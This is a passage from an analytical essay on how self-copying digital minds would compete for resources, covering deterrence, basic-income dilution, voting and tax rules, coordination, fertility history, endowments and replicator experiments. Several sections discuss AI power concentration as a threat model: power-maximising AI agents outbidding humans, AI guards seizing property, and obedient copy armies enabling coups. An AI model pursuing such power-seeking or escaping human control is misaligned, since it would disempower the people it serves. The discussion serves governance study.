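| Units of attack that one unit of defence offsets | Guards | Cost of guards | Rent lost to attackers | Rent left for the owner |
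|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 140 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 | 56 | 5.6 | 0 | 22.4 |
| 20 | 14 | 1.4 | 0 | 26.6 |

The rival's wealth does not affect these figures. A small group of humans with valuable land could hold it against a much richer rival, or against many rivals, as long as each rival weighs the resources an attack would use against the value of the land. The previous section's estimates for defending stars were less favourable because they assumed attackers who commit everything they have.

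Deterrence takes more of the owner's rent if the rival can get more out of the land than the owner can. A power-maximiser might value the land at five times its rent because it wants to fill it with copies. Even if each unit of defence offsets five units of attack, deterring this rival would take the entire rent, which leaves the owner in the same position as in the first row of the table. A rival that doesn't mind how many resources an attack uses up is even worse for the owner, because then only the size of the two forces matters.

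A small owner can also threaten to retaliate. Assadi observes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* argues that such weapons could protect altruists who pay for human welfare from rivals who do not. But spreading these weapons widely is dangerous. If 1,000 owners each have a 0.1% chance of using theirs in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

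Guards may also take the property they are supposed to protect. Boix (2014), in *State Building in Historical Perspective*, describes how "specialists in violence" can either rob producers or become their rulers by selling them protection in return for permanent payments. The choice depends partly on patience. Suppose the landowner's guards could either loot 200 once or collect 30% of the rent forever, which is 8.4 a year. Those yearly payments are worth 420 at a 2% discount rate but only 84 at a 10% rate, so patient guards would protect the land and impatient ones would loot it.

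Selection for patience should therefore favour rulers who tax over bandits who loot, and a taxed landowner still has 19.6 to spend. However, Boix expects such arrangements to collapse after sudden price shocks, which rapid growth would make more common. If the guards are AI agents, humans may also be unable to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Korinek and Stiglitz the similar worry that people who can no longer afford necessities may also be too weak to preserve their property rights.

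### Public income when claimants can copy themselves

Even without theft, copying can create new claims on what people already receive. A common proposal for a world with little human work is a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount out of taxes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds have as strong a claim to this income as humans do, rapid copying could soon exhaust it.

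Suppose a fund pays out 1,000 a year, shared equally among 50 humans and 50 digital minds who have no other income, so each receives 10. A human needs 3 to live, and a digital mind needs 1 to run. Each digital mind then makes nine copies of itself. The fund now has 550 claimants and pays each of them 1.8, so the humans starve. The digital minds still receive more than they need, so they can copy themselves again. The payment to each new copy covers its running costs until there are 1,000 claimants and each receives 1. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expect an equal stipend to fall towards the subsistence level of a digital mind.

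Each lineage has a strong incentive to start copying. If one digital mind makes nine copies while the others make none, its lineage's income rises from 10 to 92 and everyone else's falls by 8%. Dividing the fund by need would not save the humans either. Shulman and Bostrom note that a fund meant to do the most good would pay for a year of a digital mind's life before a day of a human's.

Three kinds of rule could protect the fund. A cap would limit the number of copies. A tax would charge for each new copy and add the revenue to the fund. An endowment rule would require creators to provide for their copies, for example by sharing their own income with them.

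| Rule | Digital minds | Payment to each human | Income of each new copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal income for every copy | 500 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Tax of 2 a year on each new copy | 500 | 3.5 | 1.5 after tax |
| Creators share their income with their copies | 500 | 10 | 1 |
| Cap at the original number | 50 | 10 | No new copies |

With the tax of 2, copying continues until there are 800 claimants and the payment is 3, just enough for a human. A tax of 9 would prevent any copying, because a copy would then cost as much in tax and hardware as it received from the fund.

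Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that creators could post a bond large enough to meet a copy's needs. To yield 1 a year forever, the bond must be 20 at a 5% return and 50 at a 2% return. A digital mind that lives on 1 a year and saves 9 could pay for a new copy about every two years at the 5% return, but would need more than five years at 2%. If a government doesn't raise the bond as returns fall, copies will be unable to support themselves.

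The endowment rule keeps the human payment at 10, but it doesn't stop selection among digital minds. A lineage that saves for new copies grows, while one that spends its 9 on music stays the same size. A cap on copies prevents this growth, though a capped lineage can still accumulate capital.

Such rules may look like discrimination against digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans with the same abilities. They argue that if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would restrict reproduction, because otherwise a few parents could bankrupt the welfare system.

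### Votes for copies

In the example, tenfold copying also raises the digital minds' share of the population from 50% to 91%. If every copy can vote, the digital minds can abolish the endowment rule and vote themselves an equal income. Voting rules therefore have to be in place before the copying starts. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators could share their vote with their copies, as they would their income.

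Goldstein and Salib worry in *Liberalism Forever* that if copies voted as their creator wished, whoever could buy the most computing power would win elections. They would consider denying the vote to AI systems that merely serve a particular person, since those votes would duplicate that person's. For AI systems with their own goals, the law could limit their combined share of the vote, restrict their reproduction or require their copies to vary in ideology. They think many such rules would have to be in a constitution so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them.

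A very unequal settlement might satisfy both sides. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently, and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as owning everything, because total wealth would be so large. But the settlement would be hard to maintain when humans are heavily outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it.

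### Taxes and mobile capital

Copying rules protect people who depend on a public fund, but they do little for owners who lose share because they save less. A wealth tax can help them if the government shares out the revenue. In the first section, the grower's holdings grew at 5% a year and the spender's at 4%. Suppose a government taxes all wealth at a rate τ and gives half the revenue to each type, which adds it to its holdings. The spender's share s then changes each year by

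−0.01 × s × (1 − s) + τ × (½ − s)

The first term is the spender's usual loss. The second is its net gain from the tax, which is positive while the spender owns less than half of all resources. With a 1% tax, the two balance when the spender owns 29%, so its share settles there instead of falling to zero. Even a 0.1% tax keeps its share at nearly 5%.

These figures depend on how the government counts recipients. If it pays the revenue out per head and the grower has turned itself into ten, the spender receives an eleventh of it. The spender's share under the 1% tax then settles below 5% instead of at 29%. A wealth tax therefore works much better with an endowment rule or a cap.

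The grower may also move its capital to a country that does not tax it. The revenue then disappears, and the spender's share falls as before. Genschel and Seelkopf (2015), in *The Competition State*, say that rigorous empirical work does not support the popular thesis that global markets force countries to compete for mobile capital, that cutting taxes and spending is the only good response, and that welfare states will therefore wither away. Still, software can move between countries more easily than a factory can, so digital minds may be harder to tax than past firms.

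Because land cannot move, a government that taxes the rent of 28 in the wage example keeps its revenue even if every digital mind's owner lives abroad. But this only works if the government controls the land, and nobody yet has that control in unclaimed space.

### Three ways to stop competition

Even if a government can enforce these rules at home, it may fall behind countries that reject them. Assadi calls the possible result an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory.

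Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- a world government that can ban practices that are profitable but unwanted
- coordination between many independent actors that is strong enough to do the same
- a defensive advantage so large that a group can ignore its competitors

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

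If each of the three factors is 50%, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. For equal factors to bring that bound below 5%, each condition must have about a 63% chance of arising when the earlier ones fail. Assadi does not endorse any particular numbers. The assumption of inevitability may also be too strong, because selection can be very slow when agents spend nearly the same fraction of their income.

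A world government would have to last to change the long-run outcome. Assadi notes that even one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time Earth can support life.

Coordination without a government sometimes works. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved one spot each day. They monitored one another, and no outside authority enforced the system. Agreements between states are harder. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory accordingly. The second country still has to fear that the first will use the strength it gains from its share to demand more.

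Assadi discusses possible remedies, such as large deposits that a country loses if it breaks a treaty, or robots that both sides build to enforce it. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a country may not be able to prove its strength without revealing its weaknesses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI delegates could exchange secret information, announce only the deal they reach and forget everything else.

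Such technology can also help cheaters. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software to check whether a country had dismantled its nuclear weapons. The winning program looked correct but accepted objects with very little nuclear material as genuine weapons, which would have let a country keep more warheads than it admitted. Assadi therefore thinks it is premature to assume that advanced AI systems will be able to trust one another.

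Defence might make agreements unnecessary. Because nobody could reach the Andaman Islanders, they kept their way of life while farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the continents. Their protection ended when others learned to cross the ocean. A fall in D is the equivalent in the deterrence model, and an owner that spent a fifth of its income on defence may then suddenly need to spend half.

### Copies that act as one organism

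Coordination would be easier with fewer parties. In a 2010 paper on brain emulations, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A worker in such a group might accept deletion when a newer copy could use its hardware better.

If all members of a group are exact copies with the same goal, selection has no differences to act on within the group and can affect that goal only through competition between groups. A copy that sacrifices itself for the others doesn't make the willingness to do so rarer, because the survivors share it.

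A group of copies that acts as one organism can have a surplus to spend on goals other than growth. Suppose a company of unrelated workers spends 20% of its income on supervision, and a group of copies that trust each other spends only 2%. With the same income, the group can spend 18% on music and still reinvest as much as the company does. Once its main rivals are also groups of copies, it needs that 18% for growth, unless the groups agree not to compete.

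Shulman thought that such groups could make global coordination problems easier to solve, but could also increase the risk that human values are overridden. A few large groups can negotiate more easily than billions of independent minds. But seizing power in a coup has traditionally required many willing participants, and an army of copies that never disobeys removes that obstacle.

### Whether ordinary institutions are enough

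Goldstein and Salib believe that markets under democratic government can handle most of these problems. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrial capitalism could depress wages and concentrate wealth, but did not foresee how democracies would respond. Goldstein and Salib expect voters who lose their jobs to AI to demand redistribution rather than starve. If people receive enough of the economy's income, they remain its main customers, and the economy continues to produce what they want even if AI systems do all the work.

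*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. It draws on research about oil states, whose rulers do not need their people's labour. Goldstein and Salib reply that this research concerns governments that own the oil and sell it abroad. A government that taxes privately owned AI still depends on the owners, who could refuse to pay or stop production. They add that if a single company owned all the AI, voters could easily tax or expropriate it.

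This reply is convincing only while the owners can withhold something. A government whose police and soldiers are AI agents might collect the tax without anyone's cooperation, or seize the machines. Goldstein and Salib answer a related worry by saying that AI agents may have goals of their own and may bargain with the government for a share. Such bargaining could restrain a ruler, but it would not necessarily help humans.

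Goldstein and Salib also argue that the initial distribution of resources need not be permanent, because trade moves resources to whoever values them most. This is not entirely reassuring for non-reproducing goals, because the power-maximiser in the section on saving offered the highest price for land. Goldstein and Salib judge institutions mainly by how well they satisfy preferences, and by that standard a market that serves power-maximisers efficiently is doing well. They accept that there is more cause for concern if pleasure, art or friendship is what matters.

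Most of their mechanisms operate within one society. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes, presenting joint work with Allan Dafoe at a July 2025 workshop, looked at competition between societies. According to notes by Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, the argument is that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the society competes, so selection will act on institutions. A technology that seems harmless can reduce well-being if it gives an advantage to states that treat their people worse.

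When armies and workshops need healthy, educated people, a state that neglects its citizens becomes weaker. If AI agents can do the fighting and the work, neglect no longer weakens the state, and money spent on citizens only puts it at a disadvantage against other states.

Historical research partly supports the argument. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past 200 years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power in the international system was less concentrated, because they feared attack or coercion. But pressure does not always make states treat their citizens worse. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) finds that after 1945, democracies with strong allies responded to military threats by shifting public money towards social spending, while autocracies with strong allies raised taxes and took as much wealth as they could. Heldring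 (2025), in *Historical Government*, disputes that government followed an "evolutionary" path and describes a history of innovation and frequent collapse. If states often collapse for reasons other than competition, small competitive advantages have less time to matter.

Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI answered MacInnes at the workshop. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that states can keep protecting their citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

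A simple repeated game, which is not Patell's own, shows why the number of states could matter. Two states each receive a payoff of 10 a year while both fund welfare. If one cuts welfare to build strength, it receives 13 that year, but its rival then does the same and both receive 6 a year from then on. A state that values next year's payoff at more than about 43% of this year's will keep funding welfare.

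With 50 states, this threat is much weaker. If one state cheats, the others can punish it only by cutting their own citizens' welfare, and each would rather leave that to someone else. Mistakes are also more likely. If every state has a 2% chance per decade of getting a government that cuts welfare regardless of the consequences, the chance of at least one such government is 4% with two states and 64% with 50. Patell's argument therefore gives some hope for a world with two dominant powers, but less for one with many independent colonies or groups of copies.

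### The danger of too much control

In a world with only a few powers, a few people or AI systems control almost everything. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk presents this as the central dilemma. Bargaining with power-maximisers can fail, so someone has to prevent them from arising or growing too strong, which may require limits on reproduction, technology, military power and settlement in space.

Carlsmith finds such measures frightening. Whoever enforces them has to look for dangerous rivals before they become powerful. He compares this to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who call for more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, but they may get a totalitarian or incompetent one. The controller also has to prevent selection within its own ranks, because officials who want power for its own sake may rise fastest.

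Stopping competition would also have drawbacks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits peaceful competition with much of human progress, since it lowers prices and favours useful ideas. An authority strong enough to end all competition could also stop growth and learning. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on power-maximisers. He is unsure how bad an unrestrained world would be, because all intelligent agents that can reflect on themselves might be conscious.

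Goldstein and Salib use a numerical example to argue against drastic control. They imagine a small group with good morals that has a 20% chance of seizing power and steering society towards half of the best possible value. The expected result is 10% of the maximum, which is much worse than a liberal society that is certain to reach 45%. This comparison depends on the assumed 45%. If competition would reduce the liberal society to 5%, seizing power would have the higher expected value.

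Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist to stop anyone from becoming as dominant as Assadi's world government would have to be. A liberal world that keeps these protections therefore has to rely on coordination or defence to withstand competition. It could limit the control this requires by regulating only actions that are dangerous in the models, such as unfunded copying and attacks on property, and leaving agents free to choose their goals. But enforcing even these narrow rules requires knowing how many copies are running and where, and inspectors with that knowledge could also find and shut down their political opponents.

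## Evidence from human fertility, saving and endowments

Human history can partly test these models. People have competed for land and wealth for thousands of years, and some institutions have held large estates for purposes that brought in little income. But people reproduce slowly, pass on their goals imperfectly and die, so a prediction that fails for humans could still hold for minds that copy themselves.

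### Incomes and population before industrialisation

If Malthus was right about farming societies, better land and tools should have increased their populations without raising income per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Across 147 countries in 1500, land that was 1% more productive supported about 0.58% higher population density, and a 1% longer history of farming raised density by about 1.09%. Neither had a statistically significant effect on income per person.

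The data behind this result are poor. Income estimates exist for far fewer countries than population estimates do, so a real effect on income would be easy to miss. The population figures come from a 1978 atlas that includes many guesses, and its compilers often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. If they assumed that good farmland was crowded, the figures would tend to support Malthus even if he was wrong.

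England has better records, and *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses its wage and population data from 1250 to 1870. Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels.

The cycle is Malthusian, but it took more than three centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real income raised population growth by only three to six percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took 116 or 354 years to recover half its loss, depending on whether the calculation allows for changes in the number of days people worked. In the slower case, the margin of error includes the possibility that population growth did not respond to income.

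Other researchers disagree about the speed. *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World* (Deseau, 2023) found that most of the countries it studied between the 11th and 18th centuries needed around 120 years to close half the gap, though Spain needed fewer than 50. VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* reports much faster convergence in 17 European countries between 900 and 1870, with incomes closing 2% to 3% of the gap each year. It says closing half the gap took 11 to 12 years, but those rates imply 23 to 35 years. Deseau notes that the study behind the VoxEU article interpolated its data from a mixture of historical sources.

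| Estimate | Places and period | Years to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| VoxEU | 17 European countries, 900–1870 | 23–35 |
| Deseau | Many countries, 11th–18th centuries | Mostly around 120 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | England before industrialisation | 116 or 354 |

*From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* (Pfister and Fertig, 2020) reports that in Germany between 1730 and 1870, a 10% rise in real wages raised the birth rate by 2% to 3.5%. In the 18th century, such a rise also immediately lowered the death rate by about 4%, but death rates did not follow wages over the long run.

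When population responds slowly, steady innovation can keep wages well above subsistence. In the English model, the long-run wage is

log wage = μ / (α × γ) + constant

where μ is productivity growth per decade, α measures how much production depends on land, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. The estimates for 1600 to 1800 put μ at 0.02 or 0.03, α at about 0.54 and γ at 0.03 or 0.09. With these values, wages would eventually settle at roughly two to three and a half times their level without innovation.

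Now suppose γ is a hundred times larger, because the workers are software and more hardware can be built quickly. The same innovation then raises the long-run wage by only about 1%. Keeping the human-sized premium would require productivity to grow a hundred times faster too. English workers gained from innovation because births were slow, so minds that can be copied quickly would gain much less.

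ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a historian's blog post, objects mainly to Malthus's time scale. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, because new techniques and new land arrived before societies reached their limits. Blanc and Wacziarg's *Malthusian Migrations* (2025) describes the Americas as an escape valve for European populations with persistently high fertility, and argues that emigration sped up the transition to modern growth. Both arguments depend on the limit being far away. A population that doubles every year would reach its limit long before most inventions or new territory could help.

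The same blog post's second objection does not depend on time. Two societies may both provide 3,000 calories a day, while one also has tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct. Once farming is productive enough, some people can make other things, not all of which help anyone survive or have children. In *Malthus, wages, and preindustrial growth*, Clark, Cummins and Smith infer from probate records that only 60% of English workers were in farming in 1560–1579, which left a large share, 40%, for purposes besides food.

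Landowners and rulers controlled how much of this resource was used, often spending it on wars, monuments and luxuries, and sometimes on public baths. Similarly, copied workers in the wage model earn their running costs while the landowner decides how to spend the rent.

### Farmers and foragers

The spread of farming is the clearest human case of a way of life with more people displacing one with fewer. Assadi used it as an example of a future nobody chose. Ashraf and Galor found that its effect on population lasted thousands of years. In 1500, a country whose people had taken up farming 500 years earlier than average had about half a person more per square kilometre, compared with an average density of six.

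Farming took most of the last 10,000 years to displace other ways of life. ACOUP points out that large parts of the American Great Plains and the Eurasian steppe were still grazing land 150 years ago. A small advantage would be enough to explain such a slow change. If one way of life grows 0.1% a year faster than another, its share rises from 1% to 99% in about 9,200 years, too slowly for anyone to notice much of a trend in their lifetime. Foragers' total holdings shrank along with their share, because land was limited and farmers could take it by force.

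Selection for larger populations did not eliminate spending on other goals. Ashraf and Galor, following the geographer Jared Diamond, argue that early farming supported a class of people who produced no food, including those who developed writing and science. Farming lowered most people's living standards but created a surplus that rulers could collect. Rulers spent part of it on armies, which helped farming societies spread, and part on temples and scholarship.

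### Richer people with fewer children

For centuries, wealthy English families used their money to raise more children. Clark and Hamilton found that the richest men who left wills between 1585 and 1638 had twice as many surviving children as the poorest. Using a larger sample of 14,865 wills, Clark and Cummins found in *Malthus to Modernity* that this pattern ended with marriages from about 1780. Rich men who married before then left more than four surviving children on average, while those who married later left three or fewer, about the same as everyone else.

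Wills mostly record people with property, and by 1861 only 12% of adult men left one that passed through the courts. To check for bias, Clark and Cummins traced 95 men who died in 1862 and found that those with and without such wills had almost the same number of children, 1.98 and 2.02. The link between wealth and children did not hold at the very top, where English ducal families from 1350 to 1729 generally had fewer surviving children than the average family.

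Fertility then fell across whole countries. *The economics of fertility* (Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues, 2023) follows 11 countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Women in these countries had between four and five children for most of the 19th century, but the number fell rapidly from around 1900 and settled between 1.4 and 2.1. Within countries, richer and better educated parents came to have smaller families than poorer ones.

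Income per person has risen tenfold in two centuries, and people have used the gain for schooling, comfort and leisure instead of more children. This *demographic transition* is the most obvious evidence against Malthusian models, in which population grows until income falls to subsistence. If copied minds behaved the same way, they would have a large surplus above subsistence.

The usual explanations for why richer people have fewer children give little reason to expect the same of digital minds that copy themselves. One is that parents choose between having many children and having a few whom they educate well, but a copied mind is already educated. The other is that children take up time, and women give up more income for that time as their wages rise, but making a copy takes almost none of the original's time. Doepke and colleagues report that when researchers isolate an increase in men's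 income from other changes, fertility usually rises. The negative link between income and family size has also largely disappeared within many rich countries.

### Selection for larger families

Low fertility has also lasted for only about five human generations, which has given selection little time to act. A few groups have kept having large families throughout. The Amish, a Christian group who live mainly in the United States and limit their use of modern technology, numbered about 5,000 in 1900 and about 400,000 in the mid-2020s. They grew by about 3.5% a year, doubling every 20 years. If they kept growing at this rate and the rest of the American population stayed constant, they would make up half of the total in about 190 years.

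Farming communities with high birth rates may not keep growing quickly, because farmland is limited and growth depends on children staying in the community. If couples raise six children each and all of them stay, the group triples every generation. If half leave, it grows by only 50%, and if two thirds leave, it stops growing. An exact copy of an AI agent would have no such tendency to leave, at least until it learned something that changed its mind.

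In the wider population, children inherit family size only weakly, through both genes and upbringing. In rich countries, the correlation between how many children parents have and how many their children go on to have is usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose families have two children on average, with a variance of two. Because more children come from large families, the average child grows up in a family with three children. If each additional sibling raises a person's own number of children by 0.15, the next generation will have 2.15 children on average.

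At that pace, reversing a fall from five children to two would take 20 generations, or about 600 years. If people inherited family size exactly, the average would rise by one child in the first generation. A century of small families is therefore weak evidence about where selection would eventually lead, and even weaker evidence about how fast it would act on exact copies.

The demographic transition shows that habits can spread faster than selection can remove them. According to ACOUP, it has happened in nearly every society that became richer and better educated, often faster in those that started late. Assadi suggests that rapid technological change also weakens selection, because a practice that helps under one technology has little time to spread before the next arrives. If technological change eventually slows, selection would have more time to act, and the prosperous modern era could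 be a brief exception.

The most numerous group does not necessarily own the most. Trammell and Patel argue that large families will come to own most of the world's wealth only if governments keep wealth fairly equal. Otherwise each additional child reduces the others' inheritance, and most wealth ends up with those who save. For example, the Amish could become half the population and still hold much less than half the capital.

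### How fortunes grow and shrink

Richer people save a larger part of their income. Trammell and Patel note that this pattern continues all the way up the income scale, so the cost of food and housing cannot fully explain it. Large investors also often earn higher returns. If nothing offset these two advantages, a few old families would already own nearly everything.

Division among heirs is one reason they don't. Suppose a couple splits its estate equally among its children, each child marries someone with an equal inheritance, and a generation lasts 30 years. The table shows how fast the family's wealth must grow, after all spending, for each new couple to be as rich as its parents.

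| Surviving children per couple | Growth needed without an estate tax | Growth needed with a 40% tax on each estate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% a year | 1.7% a year |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 5.4% |

A family with four children and a 5% return can spend 2.7% of its wealth each year if there is no estate tax, but only 1% if there is one. When rich English families went from four children to three, the annual growth their wealth needed to keep up with the number of heirs fell by almost a percentage point. The demographic transition therefore made large fortunes easier to keep together, as well as leaving more income for other purposes.

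Marriage and inheritance spread wealth among people, and copying could partly do the same among digital minds. A mind that divides its holdings equally among ten copies leaves each with a tenth, but together the copies hold as much as the original did. If all ten share one goal, the resources devoted to that goal do not change.

According to Galle (2025), in *Taxing Dynasties*, the United States adopted its estate tax in 1916 because people feared that the Rockefeller, Vanderbilt and Morgan families would control large parts of the economy and politics for generations. An estate tax is due when the owner dies, so an owner who never dies would not pay it.

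Heirs also spend fortunes, and new firms take business from the old ones in which families have invested. Of the 400 people on *Forbes* magazine's first list of the richest Americans in 1982, fewer than one in ten were still on the list 30 years later. Some dropped out because they died, and others because the minimum fortune needed for a place rose from $75 million to $1.1 billion, or by more than 9% a year. A family could therefore lose its place while becoming much richer.

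Many people never try to build up wealth for their descendants. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of the money people leave behind is money they hadn't spent because they died earlier than planned. People are therefore less patient than their savings suggest. A mind that does not age would have no retirement to save for and no final years in which to spend its capital, so its spending would depend much more directly on its goals.

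### Endowments with a fixed purpose

An endowment is the closest human equivalent of a patient owner with a non-reproducing goal. Its founder sets aside property, and the income pays for a stated purpose, such as prayer, teaching or care of the sick. Because an endowment has no heirs and no natural lifespan, it avoids most of the hazards that break up family fortunes.

Benjamin Franklin tested how much a small endowment could grow over two centuries. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at interest to young married craftsmen. Each city could spend part of the money after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990, Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, even after the withdrawals halfway through. But the craftsmen Franklin had in mind largely disappeared as factories replaced workshops, and the trustees had to find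 other uses for the money.

Monasteries lasted much longer and owned far more. Donors gave them land in return for prayers, and a monastery, which outlived its members, had little reason to sell it. By the 1530s, English monasteries and other religious houses owned perhaps a quarter of the country's land. The prayers also attracted more gifts, so their goal was not wholly non-reproducing.

This system ended through confiscation, not through competition from landowners who spent less. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed all the houses, around 800 of them, and took their property. Bouscasse and colleagues treat the confiscation and sale of this land as one of the main institutional changes in English land use. The monasteries had kept their share for centuries under a law that protected them, but that protection failed when the king, who controlled the law, wanted the land himself.

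Islamic endowments, or *waqfs*, met the same fate more slowly. A founder gave up property permanently so that its income would support a mosque, a school, a public fountain or the founder's own descendants. Over several centuries, waqfs came to hold a large part of the Ottoman Empire's farmland. In 1826 the Ottoman government began to bring them under a central ministry, which gave the state control of much of their income. In 1952 Egypt abolished waqfs that served families. Managers also struggled to move resources to better uses as conditions changed, because the founder's terms were supposed to hold forever.

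Surviving endowments are probably a misleading sample, since small ones that failed or lost their property left fewer records than famous ones. Still, the large cases suggest that political risk grows with an endowment's share. An owner who faces a one-in-500 chance of confiscation each year has only a 37% chance of lasting 500 years. If many owners face that risk independently, as a group they lose just 0.2% of their holdings a year, a fifth of the spender's disadvantage in the first section. But Henry's policy hit every English monastery at once, while those in Spain and Italy kept their land. Exact copies under a single government could likewise lose everything at once, and would be much safer spread over many jurisdictions.

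Modern universities have so far done better. Harvard, founded in 1636, has an endowment of more than $50 billion and spends about 5% of it each year. Part of that spending comes back as gifts from former students, so education too is only partly a non-reproducing goal. Politicians have noticed the growth of such funds, and in 2025 the United States raised its top tax rate on university endowment income from 1.4% to 8%.

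American law generally requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, which prevents most of them from growing much when returns are near 5%. Trammell and Patel point out that the rule would do little to limit their growth in an automated economy with far higher returns. At 30% a year, a foundation that paid out 5% would still grow by about 25%. They suggest that governments could also impose a minimum spending rate on individuals. If everyone had to spend at least 5% of their wealth each year, someone who wanted only to grow their wealth would gain no share relative to someone who spent exactly 5% on art. The rule would work only if officials could distinguish real spending from investment disguised as spending.

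Digital minds could solve the problem that Franklin's trustees faced. A founder could leave a copy of itself in charge, and the copy would know what the founder wanted when conditions changed. Assadi adds that if an AI system's goals drifted, its operators might be able to restore an earlier version. Such an endowment would last as long as a monastery and keep to its goals much more reliably. It would still need protection from confiscation, because a ruler could seize its land without growing faster than the endowment.

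## Experiments with replicators and observations of present AI agents

Human history includes few generations and no exact copies of people. Some molecules and small programs copy themselves many times an hour, so experimenters can watch what happens to the parts that do not help with copying. Present AI agents provide a different kind of evidence, because people decide when to start them and keep whatever the agents earn.

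### Molecules that lost their genes

Sol Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois studied Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA. The enzyme that copies this RNA also works in a test tube, where the RNA can multiply without a host or a protein coat. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen if the RNA only had to multiply as fast as possible.

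They mixed the RNA with the enzyme and chemical building blocks, let it copy for 20 minutes, and moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They made 74 transfers and gradually cut the copying time to five minutes, so the molecules that finished first supplied most of the next sample. The copying took less than 14 hours in total.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. *Viruses and Evolution* gives the original length as 4,217 units, so about 700 remained.

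The short molecule produced new copies about 15 times as fast as the original. RNA production by weight had risen by a factor of 2.6, and each molecule was 17% of the original size (2.6/0.17 ≈ 15). Shortening alone explains a factor of about six. Mills and colleagues suggested that the molecule had also come to work more efficiently with the enzyme.

The final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. Like the spender's music, the genes took time to copy and had no benefit in the test tube. The same article describes a second series with a chemical that partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three small mutations and resisted the chemical better. Selection for fast copying can therefore also add useful traits.

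Spiegelman's group supplied the copying enzyme, so an RNA molecule lost nothing by dropping genes that helped to make it. In later experiments, the RNA had to carry the gene for its own copying enzyme. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes one that started with about six billion identical molecules, spread over two billion water droplets in oil. A parasitic RNA appeared within the first two of the 120 rounds. Such parasites lack the gene and depend on the enzyme encoded by a complete molecule in the same droplet.

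*Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators* used two RNAs, one carrying the gene for the copying enzyme and the other a gene for a metabolic enzyme. Both kept replicating for 79 rounds when the researchers diluted the mixture 100-fold, instead of fivefold, whenever RNA became plentiful. Without the extra dilution, parasitic RNAs multiplied excessively. Heavy dilution probably helped because it leaves fewer molecules in each droplet, so parasites less often share a droplet with a molecule they can exploit. A gene that puts its carrier at a disadvantage can survive if its benefits go mainly to the molecules that help provide them.

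### Shrinking programs and parasites

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a similar experiment with software. Ray put one 80-instruction program that only copied itself into Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Random errors changed some of the copies. Whenever programs filled 80% of the memory, the system deleted some, starting mostly with the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

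Within a few million steps, programs of only 45 instructions typically appeared. They had no copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. A single error could create such a parasite if it caused a program to miscalculate where it ended and copy only its first 45 instructions. Parasites multiplied faster than their hosts, but once hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach. The two populations therefore rose and fell in cycles.

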